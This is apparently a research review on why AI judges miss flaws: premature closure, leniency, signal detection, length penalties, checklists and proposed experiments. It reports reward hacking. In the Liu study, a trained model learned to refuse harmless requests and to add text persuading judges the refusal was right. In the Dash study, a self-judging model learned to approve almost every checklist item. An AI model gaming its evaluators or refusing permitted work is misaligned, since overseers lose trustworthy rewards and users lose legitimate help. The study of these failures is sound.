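The metric counts only approved solutions, so an unfinished judgment can lower a model's score just as a rejection can. For Qwen3.5 models that reasoned at length, Gemma 4's judgments lowered the score by an average of 5.7 points. Counting its unfinished judgments as approvals would have removed 93% of that drop. A developer who looked only at the scores might have mistaken the unfinished judgments for strictness.

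#### Inventing flaws and following bad arguments

Long reasoning gives a judge more chances to reach a wrong verdict. Laddha and colleagues told some of their judges to act as a highly critical academic reviewer. With 10 tokens, this instruction lowered the accuracy of Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, from 88.2% to 86.9%. With 8,192 tokens, the instruction lowered it from 87.6% to 75.7%, mainly because the judge began to reject correct answers.

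The opposite instruction lowered accuracy more when the judge reasoned briefly. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to act as a supportive teacher who gives partial credit reduced its accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6% with 10 tokens, because it accepted wrong answers whose reasoning looked plausible. With 8,192 tokens, its accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 81.3%. Longer reasoning therefore seems to have helped keep this judge from being too generous, even though it lowered accuracy under ordinary instructions.

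A judge can also miss a flaw because it reasons. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM-Plus fell from 96.0% with quick verdicts to 85.5% with long ones. Its errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. According to Laddha and colleagues, the judge followed the plausible steps instead of checking the answer independently. It already had the correct answer, so a quick comparison would have been enough.

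### Judges trained on short reasoning

A judge that researchers cut off at 10 tokens hasn't been trained to work within that limit. Training would give it thousands of examples from which to learn which checks it can drop, and it might also learn to detect flaws while reading, without writing anything down. These results could therefore make brief reasoning look worse than it would be after training. They could also make it look better, because training can teach a judge to stop looking for rare flaws, and a limit imposed for one test can't.

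At Meta, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) came close to testing the effect of training a judge to reason briefly in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as their standard of good judgment and had it score answers from 0 to 9 with low, medium and high reasoning effort. They then trained three copies of Qwen3-8B, one for each effort level, to imitate its reasoning and scores, and trained them further with reinforcement learning. For the low- and medium-effort judges, they kept only examples where gpt-oss-120b reached the same decision as it did with high effort.

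| Reasoning the judge learned from | Average reasoning trace | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 43 tokens | 79.9 |
| Medium effort | 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| High effort | 982 tokens | 89.3 |

On this scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Increasing the reasoning from 43 tokens to 200 raised agreement by about 6 points, and another 780 tokens raised it by 3 more. A judge might therefore lose little agreement by cutting most of its reasoning, but much more by going from 200 tokens to 43.

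Several details weaken this evidence for the hypothesis. The low-effort judge had fewer training examples than the others (about 125,000 compared with 165,000). The judges were compared with a model reasoning with high effort, which may favour judges that reason in the same way. A larger judge with 14 billion parameters, trained to give a score without any reasoning, reached 87.8, well above the judge that wrote 43 tokens. The study measured agreement on scores, so it doesn't show whether the brief judge missed more flaws or was wrong in other ways.

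#### What happens when a model trains against these judges?

Liu and colleagues then used their judges to supply rewards for training other models. A model trained with a judge that didn't reason eventually earned nearly perfect scores from that judge, while its scores from gpt-oss-120b got worse. It had learned to exploit the judge's errors. A larger judge delayed this but didn't prevent it. The judge trained on low-effort reasoning was also easier to exploit than the one trained on medium-effort reasoning.

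Models trained against the high-effort judges earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b too. But when the researchers read the output of one of these models, they found that it had learned to refuse harmless requests and add text that persuaded judges the refusal was correct. It did this consistently across more than 100 examples. On a separate benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, its answers also beat those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing.

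Three judges that reason or come from leading developers passed an answer that refused to attempt a harmless task, which is surely a disqualifying flaw. Longer reasoning made the judges harder to exploit, but the model still learned to exploit them after enough training. Passing such an answer doesn't look much like premature closure, since a judge could read every line of it and still accept its claims.

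### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train copies of one judge with different length penalties, including none, and count the flaws each copy misses. A brief search found no such published experiment, though one may exist. The table shows how researchers made judges reason less in the closest studies.

| Study | What made the judge reason less | Result of less reasoning |
|---|---|---|
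| Laddha and colleagues | A 10-token limit and a one-word prompt | Better on mathematics for 8 of 13 judges, worse on general reasoning for 8 of 13 |
| Jayarao and colleagues | Thinking mode turned off | About 10 points less accurate |
| Larionov and colleagues | A lower effort setting | Less agreement with people on two of three sets of translations, no real change on summaries |
| Liu and colleagues | Training on shorter reasoning | Agreement 9 points lower |
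| *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* | A length penalty during training | About 3 points more accurate |

Only the story-flaw experiment in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* used a length penalty, and its result counts against the hypothesis. But its accuracy figure doesn't show how many flaws the judge missed. Training also gave no reward to answers that ran past the maximum length, so the penalty wasn't the only pressure to be brief.

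A good test would compare true negative rates between judges with similar true positive rates. Otherwise, a judge could seem better at catching flaws just because it rejects more work. The test would also include flaws that are hard to see at first glance, because a judge trained to be brief may still catch the obvious ones.

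## How can stopping too early be told apart from other causes of a missed flaw?

Counting false alarms as well as missed flaws shows whether a judge is too lenient or can't tell good work from bad. Telling premature closure from a lack of knowledge takes further tests, such as asking the judge about the flaw directly. Language models often settle on an answer well before they finish writing, and some judges recognise a problem and then ignore it. Nobody seems to have run the full set of tests on judges trained to reason briefly, so it is unclear how many of their misses are due to premature closure.

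### Five ways to pass the same flawed proof

Line 3 of the earlier proof about n² − 1 infers that a number is divisible by 8 because it is divisible by 4 and by 2. A judge could accept the proof for at least five reasons:

- It lacks the knowledge, and believes the inference is valid.
- It sets a lenient bar. It has some doubt about line 3, but not enough to reject the proof.
- It names the flaw and accepts the proof anyway.
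- Surface features sway it, such as the clean algebra or the correct final answer.
- It closes prematurely. It could have found the error, but reached its verdict without checking line 3.

Several of these causes can be present at once. Clean algebra, for example, might lead a judge to stop checking. But the remedies are different. A judge that lacks knowledge needs a reference solution or a stronger model, and a lenient judge needs a stricter standard. More checking would mainly help a judge that stopped too soon.

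### Telling a lenient judge from a poor one

Signal detection theory, from research on perception, distinguishes between how well a judge can tell flawed work from sound work and how much suspicion it needs before it rejects something. The theory assumes that every piece of work raises some suspicion. Flawed work raises more on average, but some sound work raises more than some flawed work. The judge rejects any work that raises suspicion above a threshold.

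The calculation uses the hit rate H, which is the share of flawed work that the judge rejects (its true negative rate), and the false alarm rate F, which is the share of sound work that it rejects. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity is the distance between the average suspicion that flawed work raises and the average that sound work raises, so a judge with a sensitivity of 0 can't tell the two apart. The criterion is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive criterion means the judge is lenient, and a negative one means it is quick to reject.

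Here are two invented judges:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed work rejected (H) | 40% | 70% |
| Sound work rejected (F) | 5% | 20% |
| z(H) | −0.253 | 0.524 |
| z(F) | −1.645 | −0.842 |
| Sensitivity | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| Criterion | 0.95 | 0.16 |

Judge B catches far more flaws than Judge A, but it is no better at telling flawed work from sound work. It is just stricter, and Judge A could get almost the same results by requiring less evidence before it reports a flaw.

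Which judge is more useful depends on how bad a missed flaw is relative to a false alarm. Out of 1,000 items, 100 of them flawed, Judge A misses 60 flaws and rejects 45 sound items. Judge B misses 30 flaws and rejects 180 sound items. Judge B is therefore more useful only if a missed flaw is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a general rule for where to set the bar. In a simplified form, the judge should reject when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from flawed work as from sound work, where:

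β = (share of sound work ÷ share of flawed work) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed flaw)

Verdict-only rewards treat missing a flaw and rejecting sound work as equally bad, so the best β depends on how many training examples are flawed. If 10% are flawed, it is 9, and a judge with a sensitivity of 1.38 maximizes its reward by rejecting about 18% of flawed work and 1% of sound work. With equal numbers of flawed and sound examples, the same judge would reject about 75% of flawed work and 25% of sound work. Training on mostly sound work could therefore make a judge miss about four in five flaws even if it never learns to stop early.

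#### Applying this to real judges

In the study of programming feedback by Jain and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected more of the invalid feedback than any other model, but also more of the valid feedback. Its sensitivity was about 1.07, close to the 1.08 of a hypothetical judge that rejected 25% of the invalid feedback and 4% of the valid feedback. Gemini seems to have caught more errors because it was stricter. By contrast, the proof judge that Yang and colleagues trained caught more flaws with about the same rate of false alarms, so its sensitivity rose from about 1.13 to 1.46.

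A judge that gives bad work high scores may seem lenient when it actually has trouble telling bad work from good. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 to manuscripts that were clear rejections and 6.8 to clear acceptances. Two AI reviewers that read only the text averaged 7.0 to 7.2 for every group. A reviewer that was only lenient would still have scored the better manuscripts higher. Requiring a higher score for acceptance wouldn't help these two separate good manuscripts from bad ones.

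*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used signal detection to study five AI judges. The judges assessed restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's criteria or broke one. In one task, the customer wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The flawed recommendation was too expensive, and the judge could see a review complaining about an $80 meal.

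The researchers varied how the assistant described its own work. Every judge assessed each recommendation both on its own and with step-by-step accounts of increasing detail. For the expensive restaurant, the most elaborate account falsely claimed that the assistant had double-checked the price. It seemed possible that these accounts would make the judges more trusting. Instead, they made some of the judges more suspicious:

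| Account of the work | Accuracy | Flawed work rejected | Sound work rejected | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 75% | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a false claim of verification | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Accuracy fell by ten points because the judges needed less doubt to reject a recommendation, not because they had become worse at recognising flaws. About 98% of their correct rejections named the criterion that the recommendation broke, so they weren't rejecting indiscriminately. The exact sensitivities are less reliable, because z has no finite value at 100% and researchers have to adjust rates of 100% slightly before using the formula.

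Signal detection can't tell premature closure from missing knowledge. A flaw that a judge never examined, or examined without understanding, doesn't make the judge more likely to report a problem, so both causes lower its sensitivity. Sensitivity and criterion also don't always change independently. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changes both.

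### Noticing a problem and ignoring it

*PaperAnchor* (2026) planted five wrong numbers in the text of each of 60 research papers, contradicting the rest of the paper. More than 90% of AI reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. *PaperAnchor* interprets this as reviewers seeing the errors without acting on them. That may overstate how often reviewers saw the errors, because the count includes numbers repeated in a review's summary, which a reviewer can copy without noticing that they are wrong.

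*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that AI reviewers often voiced concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it a score high enough for acceptance.

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) has more detailed evidence from judges that check factual claims. The judges read a claim and some evidence, then decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting, or is insufficient. One claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The dataset therefore labels the evidence "conflicting", but a panel of three judges chose "refutes", with an average confidence of 96%.

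Xu tested four newer judges on 150 claims with conflicting evidence. The judges wrongly chose "supports" or "refutes" for 21% to 48% of the claims, although the instructions explained in detail when to choose "conflicting" and gave three examples.

To test whether the judges had detected the conflict, Xu gave them the same evidence in a new conversation and asked only whether it contained material on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra reported a conflict in 29 of the 44 cases it had got wrong, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. They rarely reported one where they had correctly given a one-sided verdict (7.5% and 11.6% of cases), so they weren't simply answering yes. The other two judges failed a check on the method because they often reported no conflict in cases they had themselves labelled "conflicting".

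Lack of knowledge can't easily explain the mistakes of the first two judges. Premature closure could, because a judge that can recognise a conflict when asked may not have looked for one before its verdict. But in another experiment, Xu made the judges list the evidence on both sides first. When GPT-5.6 Terra still wrongly chose one side, its own list contained opposing evidence in 18 of 27 cases, as did Claude Sonnet 5's in 23 of 33. In those cases, the judges had found the evidence but gave it too little weight.

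Some of these verdicts may also be defensible. When two people reviewed 20 of the claims, one thought three should keep the "conflicting" label, and the other thought two different claims should keep it.

### Choosing an answer when none is right

Half of the medical questions that Handler and colleagues used had no correct option, so the questions test whether a model will commit to an answer it should reject. The researchers also tried adding a rule to the prompt that told the models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The table covers MedQA, one of the two question sets, and shows how often each model picked an option when none was correct.

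| Model | Ordinary prompt | With the safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |

On average, the rule reduced these mistakes from about 70% to 48% in both sets. Four of the models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on questions that still had a correct option. Grok 3 improved the most but lost noticeably more accuracy.

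The four models could evidently recognise many of the unanswerable questions but had been too willing to answer them. If they had been unable to tell answerable and unanswerable questions apart, they would have abstained about as often on both. The rule may also have made them check the options more carefully, and the results don't separate these explanations.

Handler and colleagues also tested open-ended questions. When a question lacked important details but didn't sound dangerous, the models answered without asking for more information 73% to 96% of the time. When the question hinted at an emergency, they failed to respond with enough urgency 5% to 36% of the time. Models seem more careful when a problem is obvious, which is a reason to test judges on flaws that are hard to see.

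In one deliberately misleading request, a five-year-old had classic signs of appendicitis, and the model had to write notes for sending the child home with antibiotics. Some models named appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis and still wrote the notes. They had identified the problem, so their error differs from failing to look for it, although Handler and colleagues' definition of premature closure covers both.

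### When does a model make up its mind?

Researchers can interrupt a model to find out when it settles on an answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stopped a model after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer immediately. They used multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems and tasks that involve searching or choosing a tool. Qwen3-4B changed its answer at some point on only 32% of the questions. After its last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average.

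Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models often move from tentative guesses to a stable answer in a single step. Stopping at that step shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no effect on performance.

Committing to an answer early is therefore often harmless. To establish premature closure, researchers would also need to show that the model's early answer was wrong and that further checking would have corrected it.

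A model can have a decision encoded before it writes anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, on a model's internal activity. In some cases, the probe could predict whether the model would use a tool before the model had written any reasoning. Altering that activity reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test. The model often then wrote reasons for the new decision.

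But a probe can find information that the model isn't yet acting on. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that, in step-by-step calculation, the answer a model would give usually didn't become correct and stay correct until near the end of its reasoning. How early a model settles on an answer probably depends a lot on the task.

The probability of the verdict isn't a reliable measure of doubt. Xu examined 279 verdicts by one judge, gpt-oss-120b, and the probability of the chosen verdict was never below 99.998%. In all 57 cases where the judge wrongly took a side, "conflicting" wasn't among the 20 most likely next tokens. The judge had to write its reasoning first and had already settled on a verdict in that reasoning, so any hesitation would have come before the verdict.

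The most direct evidence that committing to an answer early can cause mistakes comes from diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a response in any order. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) gave three of these models a reserved space for a one-token answer, and they filled it very early. Delaying the answer improved their accuracy more than delaying a token in the reasoning by the same amount. Ordinary language models write from left to right, so they can't fill in a final answer before writing the reasoning that precedes it, but they can still write reasoning that leads to a conclusion they have already reached.

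### What a verdict and its reasons can hide

A judge can give the wrong verdict even when its internal activity contains enough information for the right one. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on pairs of answers in which the worse answer looks better. The judges chose the right answer only 45.6% of the time, worse than guessing. Probes trained on the same judges' internal activity got 84.6% right.

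Part of that success came from surface features. The better answer was usually shorter in this test, so always choosing the shorter one would score 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored 50.7%. The judges' internal activity therefore held useful information about answer quality that didn't show in their verdicts.

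Mukherjee and Sitaram also looked for where the verdict forms in the series of layers a language model uses to process text. Changing the activity a little over halfway through the layers (a median of 58%) could already reverse the verdict, although they couldn't read the verdict directly until about 91% of the way through. They also found the internal pathways through which an answer's length and position influence the verdict.

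A probe can find information that the judge doesn't use, so the judge may contain the right answer in a form that has no effect on its decision. The probes had no advantage in two tasks where the judge scored a single answer against a list of criteria. Looking for a disqualifying flaw is more like those tasks than like choosing between two answers.

A judge's rationale often doesn't show that surface features swayed the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges pairs of answers or stories with invented labels, such as a note that one was written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. On stories, Claude 3 Haiku was 71 percentage points more likely to choose the first story when it had the recent date than when it had the older one, but it never mentioned the date as a reason.

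Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B were exceptions on factual questions, mentioning the date in 46% and 57% of their rationales. The labels still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 percentage points, so mentioning the date didn't remove its influence. *The Silent Judge*, an earlier paper by the same group (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), tested two judges, and neither ever mentioned a label.

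A rationale that praises only the winner, like those that became common after verdict-only training, could come from a judge that stopped early or from one that responded to something it didn't mention. To tell these apart, researchers need to change the work being judged or the judging conditions and see what happens to the verdict.

### Tests for premature closure

The table shows the expected results of five tests, depending on which cause is the main reason a judge misses flaws. The second test adds a trivial mistake before the serious flaw and measures how often the judge reports the serious one.

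| Cause | Flaw moved later | Trivial mistake planted first | Judge continues after its verdict | Trace cut short at several points | Judge asked about the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | No change | No change | Still misses it | Accepts throughout, even after reading the flawed step | Doesn't recognise it |
| Lenient bar | No change | No change | Calls it minor | Accepts despite some doubt | Recognises it but calls it minor |
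| Names it and accepts | No change | No change | Repeats it and still accepts | Accepts even after naming the flaw | Recognises it |
| Surface features | No change | No change | May or may not find it | Accepts from the start | Usually recognises it |
| Premature closure | Misses it more often | Reports it less often | Often finds it | Settles on accepting before checking the flawed step | Recognises it |

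No single test is enough. A judge might miss a flaw because it stopped too early or because the work's surface features swayed it, and these two explanations predict similar results. Researchers should therefore also change how the work looks while keeping the flaw. If the judge rejects the same proof when the formatting is plainer, appearance was affecting its verdict. The appearance could still have done this by making the judge stop early, in which case both explanations are right.

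#### Moving the flaw

A judge that checks from the beginning and stops partway should miss more flaws near the end. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) instead found that models were best at finding errors in the last third of financial documents, followed by the first third, and worst in the middle. That looks more like uneven attention to a long text than stopping too soon.

A language model also processes the whole document before it writes anything, so it won't necessarily check a flaw late just because the flaw appears late in the work. Moving a flaw can itself make it harder or easier to spot. The fairest test would use work with independent parts, such as a set of separate calculations, and change only their order.

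#### Planting a second flaw

People who find one target in an image often miss others, an error radiologists call satisfaction of search. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) found no sign of this when Claude and GPT-5.5 counted targets in images. The models used more reasoning tokens when there were more targets, and they stayed accurate. GPT-5.5 used more than a thousand tokens on the most crowded images.

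But a counting task requires the model to keep looking. A judge that has to accept or reject a proof could stop after the first mistake, and a length penalty would discourage it from using the extra tokens that kept these models accurate. The trivial mistake should also be too minor to justify rejection, because otherwise it would be sensible to stop there.

#### Making the judge continue

Telling a judge to keep looking can make it invent mistakes. In one example from *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-4o found one error in a passage when the prompt didn't hint at a number. When the prompt suggested there were six, it reported six, including spaces around punctuation. A Claude model reported 11 errors without a hint and two when the prompt suggested two.

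The instruction should therefore be neutral, and researchers should also use it on sound work. Suppose that continuing raises a judge's hit rate from 40% to 70%. If its false alarm rate also rises from 5% to 20%, the judge has only become stricter, like Judge B. If the false alarm rate stays at 5%, the judge's sensitivity rises from 1.39 to 2.17, so the extra checking found real flaws.

#### Cutting the trace short

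Forcing an undecided judge to answer can make it look decided. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared judges' forced immediate verdicts with their verdicts after writing, on 924 pairs of answers for which the judge would not have started with a verdict. When the order of the two answers was swapped, the forced verdict switched to the other answer 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the verdict after writing. The forced verdict had almost always favored whichever answer came first.

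A judge can also open with one verdict and then reach the other through its reasoning. Across four judges, this happened in 0% to 5.5% of cases where the judge opened with a verdict.

Researchers should repeat the test with the options in a different order and count a verdict as settled only if it stays the same over several steps. Datta and colleagues similarly ignored changes that lasted only a few sentences.

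#### Asking about the flaw

A direct question such as "Is line 3 valid?" tests whether the judge has the knowledge to recognise a flaw, but it also shows the judge where to look. A judge might recognise every flaw that someone points out and still be bad at finding flaws in a long proof, however much time it has. In that case, it misses flaws because it searches poorly rather than because it stops too early.

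Premature closure is a more likely cause if the judge recognises the flaw when asked about it and also finds it when it continues checking without a hint. As Xu did with one-sided evidence, researchers should ask the same question about sound work, because a judge that always says there is a problem would appear to recognise the flaw.

Giving the judge a reference solution isn't a good substitute for the direct question. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models still struggled to locate the first wrong step in students' solutions when they had the correct solution. They did much better with a corrected version that followed the student's approach. A model can have the right answer and still fail to compare it properly with work that takes a different approach.

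### A crossed experiment

These tests can identify premature closure in an existing judge, but they can't show that training caused it. For that, researchers would need to train copies of the same judge with different rewards. A suitable experiment would combine two kinds of reward with and without a length penalty, which makes four versions of the judge. The sensitivities in this table are invented to show what the hypothesis predicts:

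| | No length penalty | Length penalty | Loss from the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only reward | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Reward for verdict and rationale | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |

In this example, the penalty does more harm when the reward ignores the judge's reasons, and the difference between the two losses, 0.4, measures how much more. If both losses were 0.6, short reasoning would be harmful whatever the reward. If both were close to zero, the hypothesis would be wrong, at least for this judge and this penalty.

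All four versions should start from the same model and train on the same examples for the same number of steps. Half the examples should be flawed, because otherwise the judge could get more reward by becoming lenient. The researchers would also need to keep a tiny penalty from dominating the training signal when all the judge's attempts reach the same verdict, as in the earlier example of four correct attempts.

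Planting the flaws makes the rationale reward simple to define. The judge gets a reward of 1 if it rejects flawed work and identifies the planted flaw, or if it accepts sound work without inventing a serious defect. The length penalty should apply only to the reasoning before the final rationale, so that the judge isn't penalized more for explaining a rejection than for accepting.

#### What to measure

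Each flawed item in the final test should have a sound version that differs only in the flaw. The researchers should report each judge's hits, false alarms, sensitivity and criterion, as well as how often it identifies the real flaw when it rejects an item. *FLAWS* (2025) checks for this with errors planted in scientific papers, using a language model to decide whether a passage the judge lists contains the planted error. It counts a success if any listed passage does, so a test like this needs a limit on how many passages a judge can list.

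The flaws also need to be hard to catch. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, five leading models caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors, most of which were large, and raised false alarms on at most 4% of correct calculations. If all four versions of the judge did this well, the experiment couldn't show whether training had made one of them worse. Some of the flaws should also be natural mistakes, since judges rewarded for naming planted flaws may learn what planted flaws look like.

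Before training, the researchers should ask the original model about each flaw directly and analyse separately the flaws it recognises. If the trained judge misses one of these, ignorance can't be the reason unless training has damaged its knowledge. The researchers can check for that by asking the trained judge the same question and seeing whether it still recognises the flaw. They can then let it continue reasoning without a penalty or a hint, and if it finds the flaw, it had stopped too soon.

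Researchers could also cut the reasoning of the judges trained without a penalty to the length that the penalised judges use. If both groups then miss the same number of flaws, the cause is probably the lack of space. If the penalised judges miss more, training has also taught them to use the space badly. They might instead miss fewer, because they have learned to check the most important parts first.

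The experiment would have to be fairly large. With 1,000 flawed items and hit rates around 60%, the difference between the two losses in hit rate would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, assuming the four results are independent. Training the same version twice can also produce different judges, so the researchers would need to train each version several times.

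## Do checklists and forced alternatives help AI judges?

Checklists help AI judges when the items name the flaws that matter for the work being judged. Badly chosen items can make a judge reject nearly all sound work, and some judges tick an item just because the right words appear. Making a judge argue for several verdicts before picking one worked well in one experiment, but debates between judges and instructions to be strict have mostly had no effect or done harm. In the one study that compared them, training a model to recognise when it has enough evidence worked much better than prompting it.

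### Four ways to judge one flawed proof

The earlier proof about n² − 1 goes wrong in line 3, which never shows that k(k + 1) is even. Four methods would handle it differently:

- **A fixed rubric** asks the same questions about every proof. Suppose the judge scores correctness, completeness and clarity from 1 to 5 and passes anything that averages at least 4. Scores of 3, 5 and 5 average 4.3, so the proof passes even though the judge marked it down for correctness.
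- **A checklist written for the item** asks what this particular proof has to show, such as "Does the proof show that k(k + 1) is even?" It doesn't, so the judge should reject it. A careless judge might still tick the item, because the word "even" appears in line 3.
- **An instruction to argue for rejection** makes the judge build the best case against the proof before deciding. Here, that case would be about line 3. With a sound proof, the judge would have to admit that it has no case or invent one.
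- **A second judge** looks for flaws or tests the ones that someone has reported. *RubricArmor* (2026), a method for generating rubrics, includes a prompt for testing them. The judge receives one proposed failure and decides whether it occurs and whether it does substantial harm. The invalid inference meets both tests, while a complaint that the proof never defines "odd" meets only the first. The prompt adds that dismissing a complaint doesn't certify the rest of the answer.

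### The items matter more than the format

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) varied the instructions for judging a set of reports, some of them flawed. Without criteria, the judges passed every correct report, but Claude Sonnet also passed every report that had missed a finding, Haiku passed 83.3% of them and Opus 75.0%. With six hand-written checks, the judge caught every flaw and still passed about 96% of the correct reports. Presenting the checks as a list, a paragraph or a set of 1-to-5 scores made almost no difference.

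Generated checks were a disaster, because judges using them passed at most 4.2% of the correct reports.

The judges could evidently recognise a missing finding once prompted to look for it. Their earlier failure to notice it isn't clearly premature closure, though, since the original instructions hadn't asked them to check that the reports were complete.

A generic scale from 1 to 5 mostly let the pass mark set how strict the judge was. Sonnet passed 95.8% of the reports with a missed finding when the pass mark was 3, 58.3% when it was 4, and none when it was 5.

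People don't always write good checklist items either. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists don't always improve evaluation, and that items that made it worse often overlapped with human-written ones.

A judge can also fail to carry out a check on its list. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes an item that required a coding agent to merge similar tests. GPT-5.4 detected that the agent had merged some of them, but ignored the remaining repetitive tests and marked the item as met. This looks a lot like premature closure, because the judge accepted the first supporting evidence and overlooked the evidence against it.

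*RubricEval* (2026) found that judges did worst on checklist items that need strict checking of evidence or involve subjective interpretation. In a test on engineering requirements, *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) found a median miss rate of 89% for incorrect requirements and 50% for ambiguous ones. Judging correctness probably takes knowledge that the text doesn't contain, while ambiguity is often visible in the text itself.

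### Do checklists just make a judge stricter?

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) compared judging a whole answer at once with judging it one requirement at a time. A program could check each requirement, such as writing exactly three bullet points or avoiding a certain word.

| Judge | What it judged | Accepted when sound | Rejected when flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Whole answer | 47.7% | 66.2% |
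| GPT-OSS-20B | One requirement | 87.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Whole answer | 55.2% | 70.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | One requirement | 86.0% | 71.2% |

The checklist seems to have reduced false alarms much more than it reduced missed flaws. But a verdict on one requirement isn't comparable with a verdict on a whole answer, which must meet every requirement.

Suppose an answer must meet three requirements, the smaller judge accepts it only if it finds all three met, and the judge's errors are independent. The judge would accept 0.873³, or about 67%, of sound answers. It would accept an answer that breaks one requirement only if it missed that failure and found the other two requirements met. The probability of this is 0.283 × 0.873², or about 22%, so the judge would reject about 78% of such answers.

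With six requirements, the judge would accept 44% of the sound answers and reject 86% of the flawed ones. A long checklist therefore catches more flaws partly because it makes the judge reject more answers overall, including sound ones. Most of the checklists that Dash and colleagues generated for training had five to eight items.

The checklist made the judge better at telling sound answers from flawed ones, beyond any change in strictness. By the sensitivity formula from the previous section, the whole-answer judge scores about 0.36 and the three-item version about 1.21. The real improvement is probably smaller because the program ignored content. It would accept a list of two science fiction books that included *1984*, so a whole-answer judge that rejected the list because it considered *1984* political fiction would count as wrong.

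Dash and colleagues then used both kinds of judgment as rewards for training another model. With the smaller judge, the trained model scored 84.2% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, when the rewards came from the checklist, and 80.8% when they came from whole-answer judgments. With the larger judge, the checklist did slightly worse (85.0% versus 85.6%). A checklist may therefore matter less for a stronger judge.

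Their basic checklist reward was the share of items that an answer met. This works for measuring partial progress but handles disqualifying flaws poorly, because an answer that fails one item out of six still gets five sixths of the reward.

#### A judge that learned to say yes

Dash and colleagues also trained a single model to write answers and judge them against the checklist. This model could raise its reward by writing better answers or by approving bad ones. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues attribute the drop to the model answering yes to almost every checklist item when it judged.

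Training the judge on labelled examples and the model's own recent answers, and penalising yes votes on answers that had failed, reduced the problem. The best version reached 77.0%.

A reward based on known labels doesn't have this particular weakness, because approving flawed work lowers the reward. The result still shows that splitting a judgment into small questions won't make a judge careful if it is rewarded for answering yes.

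### When a marking scheme hides the flaw

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) copied correct solutions to six olympiad problems and planted errors in most of the copies. Two experts graded the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. Language models then graded them with and without a reference solution and a marking scheme, which is a detailed checklist for one problem.

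These aids improved the average grader's agreement with the experts, but three models that the researchers class as smaller did worse with them. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Grader | Agreement without aids | Agreement with aids | Average error without aids | Average error with aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.08 | 2.4 points | 3.1 points |
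| GPT-5 Mini | 0.46 | 0.42 | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 1.9 points | 2.2 points |

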